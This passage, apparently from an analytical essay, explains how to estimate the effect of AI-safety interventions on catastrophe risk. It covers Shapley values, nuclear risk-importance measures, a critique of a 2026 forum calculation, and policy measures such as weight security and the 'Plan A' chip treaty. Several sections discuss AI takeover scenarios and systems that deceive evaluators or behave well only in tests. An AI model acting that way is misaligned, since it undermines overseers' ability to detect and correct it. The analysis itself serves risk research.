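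A single chain of steps, however finely divided, cannot easily represent a cause that affects several steps at once. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published a summary report in 2022, instead mapped the debate as a network of linked questions. The questions cover possible routes to advanced AI, the speed of progress, whether trained systems develop goals of their own, and the success of safety research. The answers feed into several scenarios, including loss of control, and users can enter probabilities for the answers in the project's software.

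In a network of this kind, whether the world is careless or careful, as in the earlier example, would be a separate question with arrows leading to all three steps. An analyst who thought an intervention would make the world more careful could change that one probability, and the probabilities of all three steps would change with it. The analyst could also link the speed of progress to both the difficulty of alignment and the chance of learning from accidents.

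The drawback is that the analyst has to estimate more probabilities. Carlsmith's chain needs only six because it follows a single path. If each of six yes-or-no questions could depend on all the earlier ones, the analyst would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. Leaving out some of these dependencies makes the number manageable, but each omission assumes that one answer has no direct effect on another.

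## How the effect of an intervention is calculated

Changing one probability in a chain or network shows what an intervention would achieve if somebody carried it out, but not how likely that is. It also hides the fact that the same measure may work well in one branch and do nothing in another. A fuller calculation goes branch by branch:

expected reduction = sum over branches of (branch probability × probability of adoption × effectiveness in that branch).

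The branch probability is the probability of a catastrophe of that kind without the intervention. Adoption means someone carries out the intervention. Effectiveness is the fraction of the branch's catastrophes that the intervention would prevent if adopted. It is zero if the intervention doesn't affect the branch, and negative if it makes those catastrophes more likely. The result is in percentage points.

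The middle term, which is easy to get wrong, is the probability that a measure is adopted in futures that would otherwise end in catastrophe. This may be lower than the overall probability of adoption, because careful governments are more likely to adopt safety measures and less likely to need them. If a measure has a 50% chance of adoption overall but only 30% in those futures, using the 50% overstates its effect by two-thirds.

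### The baseline

Any estimate of an intervention's effect compares two futures, one with the intervention and one without it. Cotton-Barratt, in a series on how to prioritise research, stresses the need to compare what happens with and without extra investment in a problem. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, similarly defines an agent's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with the agent minus its value without the agent. Neither formulation specifies what everyone else does in the future without the intervention. Analysts usually assume either that nobody takes any further action or that people do what they are already expected to do.

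The choice of baseline can change the estimated effect several-fold. Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody does anything more, and a safety law with a 50% chance of passing would cut it by 3 percentage points. The expected risk is then 18.5%. A campaign that raises the law's chance of passing from 50% to 60% lowers the expected risk by another 0.3 points. Measured against no further action, the campaign would appear to lower the risk by 1.8 points (60% × 3), but 1.5 of those points were already expected without it.

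Confusing the two baselines can also make an analyst count the same benefit twice. A forecaster's unconditional probability of catastrophe already includes the effect of the safety work they expect. If that probability is 18.5% and the analyst subtracts 1.5 points for the law, the resulting 17% includes the law's benefit twice.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the baseline is no further action. The total probability of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and loss of control accounts for half of it. Two measures, X and Y, are being considered.

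| Branch | Probability of catastrophe | Effectiveness of X | Effectiveness of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected misaligned systems | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| Authority handed over too early | 4% | 25% | 50% |
| Gradual displacement of people | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| All other AI catastrophes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

X has a 50% chance of adoption, assumed to be the same in every branch, so its expected reduction is

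50% × (4 × 50% + 4 × 25%) = 50% × 3 = 1.5 points.

Y has a 20% chance of adoption, which gives

20% × (4 × 50% + 4 × 50%) = 20% × 4 = 0.8 points.

Y would reduce risk more than X if adopted, but X's expected reduction is nearly twice as large. Y would need a 37.5% chance of adoption to match it. X's expected reduction of 1.5 points is 15% of the loss-of-control risk and 7.5% of the total risk. Even if X were certain to be adopted, 17 of the 20 points of total risk would remain.

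### Two measures together

Adding the two results gives 2.3 points, which is too high if X and Y would sometimes prevent the same catastrophe. If each measure works as well on the catastrophes the other would miss as on the rest, then with both in force, 25% of the catastrophes from undetected systems still happen (50% × 50%), as do 37.5% of those from early handovers (75% × 50%). Together the measures therefore prevent 3 points in the first branch and 2.5 in the second, a total of 5.5, compared with 7 from simple addition.

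The expected reduction also depends on whether X and Y are adopted in the same futures. In the third column below, adopting X does not affect whether Y is adopted. In the fourth, Y is adopted only if X is, perhaps because both use the same inspectors.

| Measures adopted | Reduction | Probability if adoption is independent | Probability if Y requires X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5.5 points | 10% | 20% |
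| X only | 3 points | 40% | 30% |
| Y only | 4 points | 10% | 0% |
| Neither | 0 points | 40% | 50% |
| **Expected reduction** | | **2.15 points** | **2.0 points** |

The expected reduction in risk is smaller in the fourth column because Y is adopted only where X has already reduced the risk. Each measure's own chance of adoption is unchanged, so an analyst who estimated them separately wouldn't notice the difference.

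The 5.5 points assume a degree of overlap between X and Y that few analysts could check. If X and Y prevent entirely different catastrophes, together they prevent 7 points, and the simple sum of 2.3 is correct. At the other extreme, Y would prevent everything that X prevents, so the two together would prevent only Y's 4 points. The expected reduction would then be 2.0 points if X and Y are adopted independently and 1.7 if Y requires X.

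### Rescued futures that end badly anyway

A future that avoids loss of control can still end in another catastrophe, for example if people use AI systems they control to start a war or make a pathogen. If this happens in a fifth of the futures where X prevents loss of control, X lowers the total probability of catastrophe by 1.5 × 80% = 1.2 points. The probability of loss of control still falls by 1.5 points, but the probability of other catastrophes rises by 0.3 points, so counting only the first change overstates the benefit.

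The discount should be the probability of another catastrophe in the futures where the intervention prevents loss of control. This may be well above the general rate, because people in those futures are probably more careless than average, and the same carelessness could lead to another catastrophe. A discount of a fifth can therefore be reasonable even though other catastrophes have a probability of only 10% in the example, or 11% (10 out of 90) among futures that avoid loss of control from the start.

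### Credit for a joint effect

If X and Y are adopted independently of each other, together they remove 2.15 points. An analyst who counts X first credits it with 1.5 points and Y with the remaining 0.65. An analyst who counts Y first credits it with 0.8 and X with 1.35. Both divisions add up to 2.15, and nothing about the measures makes one order more correct than the other.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, credits each intervention with its average added effect over all possible orders. X gets (1.5 + 1.35) ÷ 2 = 1.425 points and Y gets (0.8 + 0.65) ÷ 2 = 0.725. The credits always add up to the joint effect, and contributors who add the same amount get the same credit. In *Shapley values an introductory example*, two card players with different hands receive equal values because each adds the same number of points to the team's score.

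If Y can go ahead only alongside X, Y adds nothing when counted first and 0.5 points when counted second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.25 points, which is about a third of what it was, even though its effectiveness and chance of adoption are unchanged.

Sempere recommends Shapley values over counterfactual impact, with what he calls "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". The main practical argument, made in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Shapley values*, is that two funders who each claim the full effect of a joint project will count it twice. But a funder who follows the Shapley value when others have already committed can make a bad choice. Once X has become law, Y would remove another 20% × 2.5 = 0.5 points, while its Shapley value would be (0.8 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.65. If the same money could remove 0.6 points elsewhere, the funder should spend it there,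 even though Y's Shapley value is higher than 0.6.

### The conventions of nuclear engineers

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have faced the same problem for decades. They describe accidents in terms of minimal cutsets, which are combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident but wouldn't be if any one failure were removed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a plant that loses outside power and all its emergency diesel generators. Adding a broken electric cooling pump would make the combination non-minimal, because the pump would already have no power.

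Engineers then use importance measures to rank the individual failures. One measure, risk reduction worth, compares the present risk with the risk if a feature never failed, either as a ratio or as a difference. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends it for choosing which features to improve. Another, the Fussell-Vesely measure, is the probability, given that the accident has happened, that at least one of the cutsets behind it contains the failure in question (Haugen and Rausand, *Importance of Basic Events*).

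The two measures differ when an accident has more than one sufficient cause. If two independent routes to catastrophe each have a probability of 20%, the total probability is 20% + 20% − 4% = 36%, where 4% is the probability that both occur. Blocking one route lowers the total to 20%, a reduction of 16 percentage points.

| Convention | Credit to each route | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely | 20 ÷ 36 = 56% | 111% |
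| Risk reduction worth (difference, as a share of the total) | 16 ÷ 36 = 44% | 89% |
| Shapley value | 18 ÷ 36 = 50% | 100% |

The Fussell-Vesely measure counts the 4% in which both routes occur toward each of them. Risk reduction worth counts it toward neither, because blocking only one route wouldn't have helped in those cases. *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) explains that the difference is negligible in reactor safety, where two cutsets rarely occur together. In its glossary, the NRC even calculates the Fussell-Vesely measure by setting a failure's probability to zero, which gives the 44%. The choice of definition matters for AI risk, where some analysts give several routes a substantial probability.

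Both engineering measures can also assign too much total credit when a catastrophe has several necessary causes, as in the mixed cases of war described earlier. If the 4% from undetected misaligned systems requires both a misaligned system and a failure of monitoring, both measures credit each cause with all 4 percentage points, while the Shapley value credits each with 2.

The engineering and game-theory conventions sometimes give the same result. One reliability measure is the probability that a given failure is the one that finally brings the system down. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip proved that this measure equals the Shapley value if nobody repairs anything and all orders of failure are equally likely. Equal likelihood is a poor assumption for AI, where reckless competition would normally come before a failed attempt to shut a system off. The measure would assign zero to a cause that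 always comes early and is never the final failure, however much it contributed.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, called the definitions "somewhat arbitrary" in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). It preferred to judge decisions by their effect on the overall frequency of accidents wherever engineers could calculate it. It also warned that a group of components can be important even if no single member is. For example, if two independent routes to an accident each have a 90% probability, the total risk is 99%. Blocking one route reduces the risk by only 9 percentage points, but blocking both eliminates it. An analyst who assessed the two interventions separately might reject both.

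### The difficulty of alignment

An intervention reduces risk only in futures where it changes the outcome. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a 2023 forum post, builds on a spectrum proposed by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from "alignment is very easy" to "alignment is impossible". An intervention makes no difference at the easy end, because developers would have built safe systems without it, or at the hard end, because no intervention works there.

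X's 50% effectiveness against undetected systems could come about as follows (again with invented numbers).

| Difficulty of alignment | Probability | Chance of catastrophe without X | Contribution to risk | Removed by X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Moderate | 40% | 5% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Too hard for X | 10% | 20% | 2 points | 0 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **4 points** | **2 points** |

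In this table, X either always works or never works, depending on how difficult alignment is, and the 50% reflects uncertainty about that difficulty. Two researchers who understood X equally well could put its effectiveness at 100% and 0% if the first was sure that alignment is moderately difficult and the second was sure that it is very hard. A large overlap between measures is also more likely when their effectiveness depends on difficulty in this way. If Y has the same limits as X, both prevent the same 2 points in this branch, and adopting both prevents no more than adopting either one.

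*Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has a more general model. It compares two city council votes that a lobbyist gives even odds of passing. In the first, the members are undecided. In the second, the mayor has decided and most members will follow, so only the lobbyist is uncertain about the outcome. Lobbying is much more promising in the first case.

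The model assumes that each unit of effort raises the log-odds of success by a fixed amount α. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The probability of success, p, then rises by about α × p × (1 − p). If α is 0.1, a unit of effort adds about 2.5 percentage points when p is 50%, but only about 0.2 points when p is 2% or 98%.

If the analyst doesn't know p, the expected gain is

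α × [m × (1 − m) − variance],

where m is the average of the possible values of p and the variance measures how widely they are spread. If p is equally likely to be 2% or 98%, the average is 50% and the variance is 0.23. The term in brackets is then 0.25 − 0.23 = 0.02, so effort achieves about 92% less than if p were known to be 50%.

Forethought applied this to the chance that a surviving civilisation achieves a mostly great future and found that uncertainty about p reduced the expected gain by about 60%. It guessed that the reduction would be smaller for survival, which includes avoiding an AI takeover, because there is more evidence about survival. Nuclear near misses, for instance, make it hard to believe that survival was guaranteed. The model doesn't determine the size of α, which may differ between problems or shrink as work continues, so a very low chance of success doesn't prove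 that effort is wasted.

### The size of a branch and the value of more work

The probability of a branch only sets an upper limit on how far work on it can reduce risk. In the example, gradual displacement is half as likely as undetected misalignment. Suppose another $100 million would prevent 1% of the catastrophes from undetected misalignment, which many people already work on, and 5% of those from gradual displacement. The money would then reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points if spent on undetected misalignment and by 0.1 if spent on gradual displacement.

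A branch may also be small because existing safeguards work. Vesely and colleagues have a second measure for this, risk achievement worth, which compares the present risk with the risk if a safeguard always failed. If a safeguard fails 5% of the time and so contributes 1 percentage point to a total risk of 20%, perfecting it would remove only that point. If it always failed, its contribution would rise to 20 points and the total risk to 39%, nearly twice the present level. A funder who looked only at potential reductions might make the serious mistake of cutting the safeguard's budget.

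### The April 2026 calculation

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026 by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, tries to calculate directly the value of adding one junior safety researcher. The result was $13.6 million over a career of 3.6 years. To do as much good by donating to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save lives, the student would have to give an average of $5.1 million a year.

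The career is so short because it starts in 2029 and ends with the arrival of AGI, assumed for 2033. These are the main inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
| Relative reduction in risk per doubling of research | 5% | The low end of a forum commenter's suggestion |
| The student's output | 1.7 researcher-years | Norwegian data on academic productivity |
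| The field's total output | About 15,000 researcher-years | Size of the field |
| Part of the output that nobody else would supply | 30% | The student's judgement |
| People at stake | About 90 billion | Birth rates and other extinction risks |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 |

The headline figure is about twice what these inputs imply. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. Multiplying that by 5%, 0.75% and 30% gives a reduction of about 1 in 54 million in the probability of catastrophe. With 90 billion people at stake, that saves about 1,650 lives, worth $6.6 million at $4,000 each. The equivalent annual donation would be about $2.5 million instead of $5.1 million. The calculator behind the post may use a value that differs from the text.

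One of the sensitivity checks is also inconsistent with the calculation. According to the post, lowering the effect of a doubling from 5% to 3% reduces the annual figure to $1 million. But the annual figure is proportional to this effect, so it should fall only to about $3.1 million, or to $1.6 million if the probability of catastrophe also drops to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

A month after publication, a member of Samotsvety pointed out a much larger error. The group's 2022 estimate was 25%, and the student couldn't say where the 0.75% had come from. Using 25% would make the result 33 times as large. The post also cited an AGI forecast from January 2026 that didn't exist; the group's real forecast was from January 2023. The student had used an AI model to find sources and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what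 sceptical assumptions imply.

The 5% would be uncertain even if the arithmetic were correct, and the student calls it the least certain input. It combines two terms of the formula, since research has to produce a working method and developers then have to adopt it. It also applies to all AI catastrophes. If loss of control accounts for half of them and the research doesn't help prevent the rest, the benefit falls by half.

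A constant 5% per doubling is roughly what one would expect if the remaining risk were spread evenly over the next 20 doublings of effort, which is about a million-fold increase. Someone who thought the solution must lie within the next five doublings would use 20% instead, and someone who thought today's research has no bearing on future systems would use a figure near zero.

The result also depends on the baseline. The 15,000 researcher-years are close to what the field's 1,100 people would produce over seven years if their number kept growing by 21% a year, so the figure seems to include work that others are expected to do. Against a baseline of 5,000, the same 1.7 years would count three times as much.

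The student uses the 30% to account for the chance that someone equally good would otherwise take the job. The student supports this figure by noting that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, are growing by 80% a year while the number of working researchers grows by 25%. This could equally be evidence against it, because a surplus of applicants makes each one easier to replace.

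The post allows for the chance that humanity survives AI but later dies out for another reason. It assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance of extinction from causes other than AI in each generation, so the expected number of future births is 3.3 ÷ 0.02 = 165 billion. The post halves this because the catastrophe might not be permanent, then adds the 8 billion people alive today, which gives about 90 billion. With a 1% risk per generation, the total would be 173 billion and the value of the career would nearly double. The student chose 2% to be deliberately pessimistic, but the figure has little empirical basis.

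The model leaves out the possibility that safety work does harm. One commenter argued that much past research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student suggested a 90% chance that doubling research lowers risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%, which averages to a reduction of 8%. Another commenter cited the default settings for a small AI safety project in a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. These give a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 30% chance that it is harmful.

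*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, another calculation from April 2026, has the same problem. It describes its numbers as having "gigantic error bars" and predicts that some people's work will be net negative, though everyone seems to disagree about whose.

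## Which interventions address which loss-of-control scenarios

For most safety measures, nobody has published an estimate of how much they would reduce risk, even one as rough as the student's 5% fall per doubling of research. Researchers have mostly argued about how a measure would work and when it would fail, though a few have guessed how much risk would remain.

| Measure | Mainly addresses | Leaves largely untouched | Works only if |
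|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Takeover by misaligned systems | Gradual displacement; coups with obedient AI | The problem is solvable in time and developers use the solution |
| Testing and monitoring standards | Systems whose dangers show up in tests | Systems that behave well only in tests | Developers comply or governments make them |
| Security of model weights | Theft by careless or hostile groups | A developer's own misaligned system | Defences hold against governments as well as criminals |
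| A cautious leading developer | Takeover by the first very capable systems | Dangerous systems that rivals build later | The lead lasts and its owner spends it on safety |
| An agreed slowdown | Races and sudden takeovers | Gradual displacement | The United States and China agree and can check on each other |
| Limits on access | Failures in power grids, armies and AI laboratories | Systems that can obtain access for themselves | Operators give up some of the benefits of AI |
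| Emergency response | Incidents that people notice and can still contain | Irreversible or very slow loss of control | Detection comes early |
| Agreements with AI systems | Misaligned systems that doubt they could win | Systems confident of winning | Each side believes the other's promises |

The first four measures make up a 2023 playbook for avoiding AI takeover. Its author avoids the word "plan" because it suggests near-certain failure without one, and sees a real chance of survival even if the safety field hardly grows. The playbook's central claim is that modest success with a measure helps a little, and large success could put humanity in a very good position even if the others go poorly.

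### Alignment research

Modest advances in alignment research could be enough to align the first systems of roughly human ability if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. For instance, more accurate feedback in training would give a system fewer chances to score well by deceiving its human evaluators. A convincing demonstration that a system had learned to hide its misbehaviour could also win support for regulation. A major success would be a method that works on systems far beyond human ability and is cheap enough for every developer to use, but the playbook doesn't expect one soon.

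Such a method would remove most of the active form of loss of control. It would not help people displaced by obedient machines, and it could make coups easier, since plotters also want systems that follow instructions. Stix and colleagues add that an aligned system could still fail through what they call a pure malfunction, so some accidental loss of control would remain.

Apart from the 5% per doubling, the published numbers are estimates of the risk that remains after an intervention. In 2023, one alignment researcher gave a talk on how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. The researcher later put the chance of takeover at 10–20% if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years. The researcher thought that with better coordination, people could aim for about 1%. There is no matching estimate of the risk if companies skip the plan,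 so its effectiveness can't be calculated.

### Testing and monitoring standards

A standard ties a test result to an obligation. In the playbook's example, a developer whose system seems able to copy itself and survive on its own must delay release and any large increase in scale until it has given strong assurances about security and alignment. Even a voluntary standard with significant gaps could discourage recklessness, because staff and customers might prefer companies that comply. Governments could later copy the rules and hire the auditors, and the United States could press other countries to follow without a treaty. A serious concern in the playbook is that standards could slow down careful companies and let careless ones overtake them.

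A newer proposal would give testers much more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading company with "employee-like access", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and OpenAI followed, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

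Standards depend on tests that reveal the danger. Somani and colleagues warn that people can modify openly released models with little oversight, and that models may operate differently in testing environments. Standards are therefore weakest against deceptive systems, which are a large part of the reason for having standards. There is no published estimate of the effect of standards alone, but the next section covers a Delphi study (a survey in which experts answer in several rounds) that compares risk with and without mitigation.

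### Security of model weights

Good security keeps a trained model away from people who would run it with fewer precautions. It also protects a careful developer's lead, which disappears if a rival can copy the model. The playbook describes present security as poor and suggests that a few very good specialists could make a large difference. A realistic aim is to make theft slow and unreliable even for a government. A delay of months would be useful, and thieves might need the surrounding software and working methods as well as the model.

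Security does nothing about a misaligned system that its own developer chooses to deploy, and it does little about gradual displacement. Nobody has quantified its benefit. One author rejects the views that security work is hopeless and that extra effort is redundant because AI companies will hire security staff anyway.

### A cautious leading developer

A company that is competitive and unusually careful can fund safety research and set an example for other companies. If it is several months ahead, it can also pause at a dangerous point and use its own AI systems for safety work before anyone overtakes it.

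The playbook, whose author discloses being married to Anthropic's president, calls this the trickiest measure and the one with the greatest potential for harm. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's leaders will keep their word, and there is nearly always an argument for moving fast now to do good later. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages others both to race and to adopt its precautions, which does more harm than good if the precautions are inadequate.

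The rough estimate for this measure comes from a critic of an earlier essay by Amodei, who put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at around 40% overall, and at perhaps 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead. The critic expected a lead of two or three years, well spent, to lower the risk substantially further, but thought such a lead unlikely. The 20-point difference can't be read as the effect of a three-month lead, because the 40% is an average over all futures, including some with a careful leader, and a future in which Anthropic is ahead may differ from the others in many ways.

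### Whether one large success is enough

Two measures are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. The claim that one large success could suffice implies that the measures are substitutes. Suppose the risk is 20% and a standard would halve it, removing 10 percentage points. If a cheap and reliable alignment method has already cut the risk to 2%, halving it removes only 1 point.

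Smaller successes, by contrast, often reduce risk more when combined than they would separately. Suppose a careful developer's lead would lower the risk by 6 points if nobody stole its model. Theft has a 60% chance with present security and a 20% chance with better security. The lead alone then lowers the risk by 2.4 points. Better security alone doesn't lower it in this example because there is no lead to protect. Together they lower it by 4.8 points, twice the sum of their separate effects, so assessing each measure by itself would undervalue the pair.

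The playbook partly concedes this, saying that the claim about large success hardly applies to security. A large success with standards works mainly by slowing everyone down and increasing investment in alignment, and a developer's lead is useful only if a few months of research can achieve something. The claim is most convincing for alignment research. The other measures mostly give that research more time or protect it, so they are better seen as complements to it until it succeeds.

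### Plan A

The most ambitious way to gain time is an international agreement. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) from 2030 to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* describes this "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

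The agreement works by controlling computer chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains that only a few companies can design or manufacture AI chips. The two governments would jointly supervise new production and trace existing chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. All new and traced chips would go to data centres that the other side can inspect. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, the monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

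From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the middle of the decade they would pause at the level of the best human experts and put vast numbers of AI systems at that level to work on alignment. The pause could last until alignment was solved. Companies would have to publish their research so that outsiders could see which values they were giving their systems.

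Plan A addresses sudden takeover and the competition that makes it more likely, but it does much less about gradual displacement. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live comfortably on a dividend from the state. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar conditions for gradual disempowerment.

The authors give a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. If "more likely than not" means 50%, and if both numbers describe the same outcome, adopting the plan would lower the risk by 35 percentage points. Multiplying by the chance of adoption gives an expected reduction of 1.75 to 7 points. This estimate is rough, since the two outcomes may differ and governments willing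 to sign such a deal would probably have been more careful anyway.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter agreement. A coalition led by the same two countries would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could proceed safely. People would keep access to existing applications. Some supporters hope for a pause of more than 25 years. A member of the Plan A team called this halt a serious proposal that might even be better than their own.

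### The value of an extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He was responding to AI's growing role in building its own successors and to the break-in at Hugging Face. He warned that misaligned agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months.

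His proposal starts with the embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would later try to involve the rest of the world. He does not want to halt training, and he insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies.

He believes that "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models provide so much information about what goes wrong. He gives no probability. His critic from the earlier exchange doubts that lessons from today's models will apply well to later systems, which may work quite differently if AI systems compress many years of progress into one.

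Kokotajlo expects alignment to take longer. Very capable systems might hide their failures until it is too late, so researchers can't simply test, correct and try again. Developers might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with another design. He thinks a few months is too short and more than a year is probably necessary. He isn't sure a decade would be enough, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be with only human researchers. A few years might be enough with very large numbers of fast, honest AI assistants.

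This disagreement is about how long alignment will take. In the invented example below, catastrophe follows whenever developers go ahead before they are ready. An optimist and a pessimist agree there is a 60% chance that developers will be ready without any delay.

| Extra time needed | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Up to 2 years | 30% | 5% |
| 2 to 10 years | 5% | 20% |
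| More than 10 years | 5% | 15% |

The optimist and the pessimist both start with a 40% risk. Two extra years lower it to 10% for the optimist but only to 35% for the pessimist. Another eight years would remove 5 more percentage points for the optimist and 20 for the pessimist. Someone who shares the optimist's view might reasonably settle for a domestic slowdown, while the pessimist needs a treaty.

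Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to pause AI research. In a second essay in November 2026, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

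Neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed eager for a slowdown in September. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In the July interview, Kokotajlo suggested that the United States could regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks this would slow China too, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress.

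### Cheating and collapse

A country could sign the agreement and keep a secret programme. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that such a programme would stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, so it thinks countries would have little reason to cheat. A reader objected that a country might join just to slow America down, and so could benefit from cheating even if its secret programme failed. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain. Inspectors could also find something suspicious but disagree about whether it was an accounting error.

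Another objection is that controlling data centres may not be enough. If someone published a much more efficient way to train AI, a dangerous system might run on ordinary hardware that no inspector could track. One commenter therefore wanted to restrict the sharing of research, which is nearly the opposite of Plan A's openness. A member of the Plan A team replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both kept such a method secret, each could use it without the other knowing.

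The agreement could also collapse after years of apparent success. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this might leave the world in more danger than if nobody had signed, because Plan A holds back software while the stock of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in chips makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year could be over in about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033 (25 times faster), or within a day if it broke down in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

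Plan A tries to deter violations by placing each country's new data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government could detect a violation and act within days, and doubts even more that it would want to. In the exchange, the victim would lose its own data centres and the factories and robots that by then make up most of its economy. Forethought would start by freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. The drawbacks are that larger models with readable reasoning are probably safer than smaller, more opaque ones, and that software leaks to secret programmes more easily than chips do.

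Whether the danger of collapse outweighs the benefits depends on the risk without a deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 10% if the agreement holds and 90% if it collapses. With a collapse probability of q, the overall risk is

10% × (1 − q) + 90% × q.

If the risk without a deal is 50%, the agreement reduces it as long as q is below 50%. If the risk is 20%, q has to be below 12.5%. People who are very worried about AI therefore have good reason to accept a deal that would be too fragile for people who are only moderately worried.

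The length of the pause matters for the same reason. Astral Codex Ten notes that the strategic arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A deal with a 5% chance of failing each year would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 28% chance of lasting 25. Longer pauses also give hidden programmes more time, and they give technology time to improve until smaller groups can develop dangerous AI.

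### Concentrated power and delayed benefits

An agreement that lets governments inspect every large data centre gives them a great deal of power. A critic quoted in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* worried that the two governments could begin with Plan A and drift into a more authoritarian version. A defender replied that every other plan carries the same risk, and that Plan A at least spreads advanced AI across more companies and countries. The policy analyst Séb Krier objected that the plan leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* flatly denies this.

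Forethought worries that Plan A would leave China much better placed to win the AI race if the deal collapsed. The plan would raise China's share of the world's AI computing power from about 8% to 20% and cut the American share from 80% to 35%, while public research would close the gap in methods. Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator, but it still judges that the plan lowers the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

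Delay could also mean more deaths from diseases that AI would have helped cure. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". His plan allows current AI to spread, and in its scenario the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. If that figure is right, people in the scenario give up much less than the word "slowdown" suggests. They would lose more under a full halt, which would keep AI at roughly its present level.

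A long delay would also leave humanity exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent. As alignment improves, the risk of building advanced AI falls until it is smaller than these other risks. Astral Codex Ten guesses that this will take decades, not centuries.

### Limits on what deployed systems can access

Operators can limit the damage from a failure without knowing whether a system is misaligned. Stix and colleagues recommend controlling a system's deployment context (where and for what purpose people use it), its affordances (which tools and resources it can reach) and its permissions (what it is authorised to do with them). For example, an assistant might be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post. Each system should get only the affordances and permissions it needs for its task.

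They advise particular care with critical infrastructure, the military and AI research, where a failure could spread quickly. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. These limits address malfunctions as well as misaligned systems. They also help against passive loss of control, if people keep making the important decisions that AI is kept out of. But limits can fail if they are implemented badly, as happened with Anthropic's misconfigured test machines.

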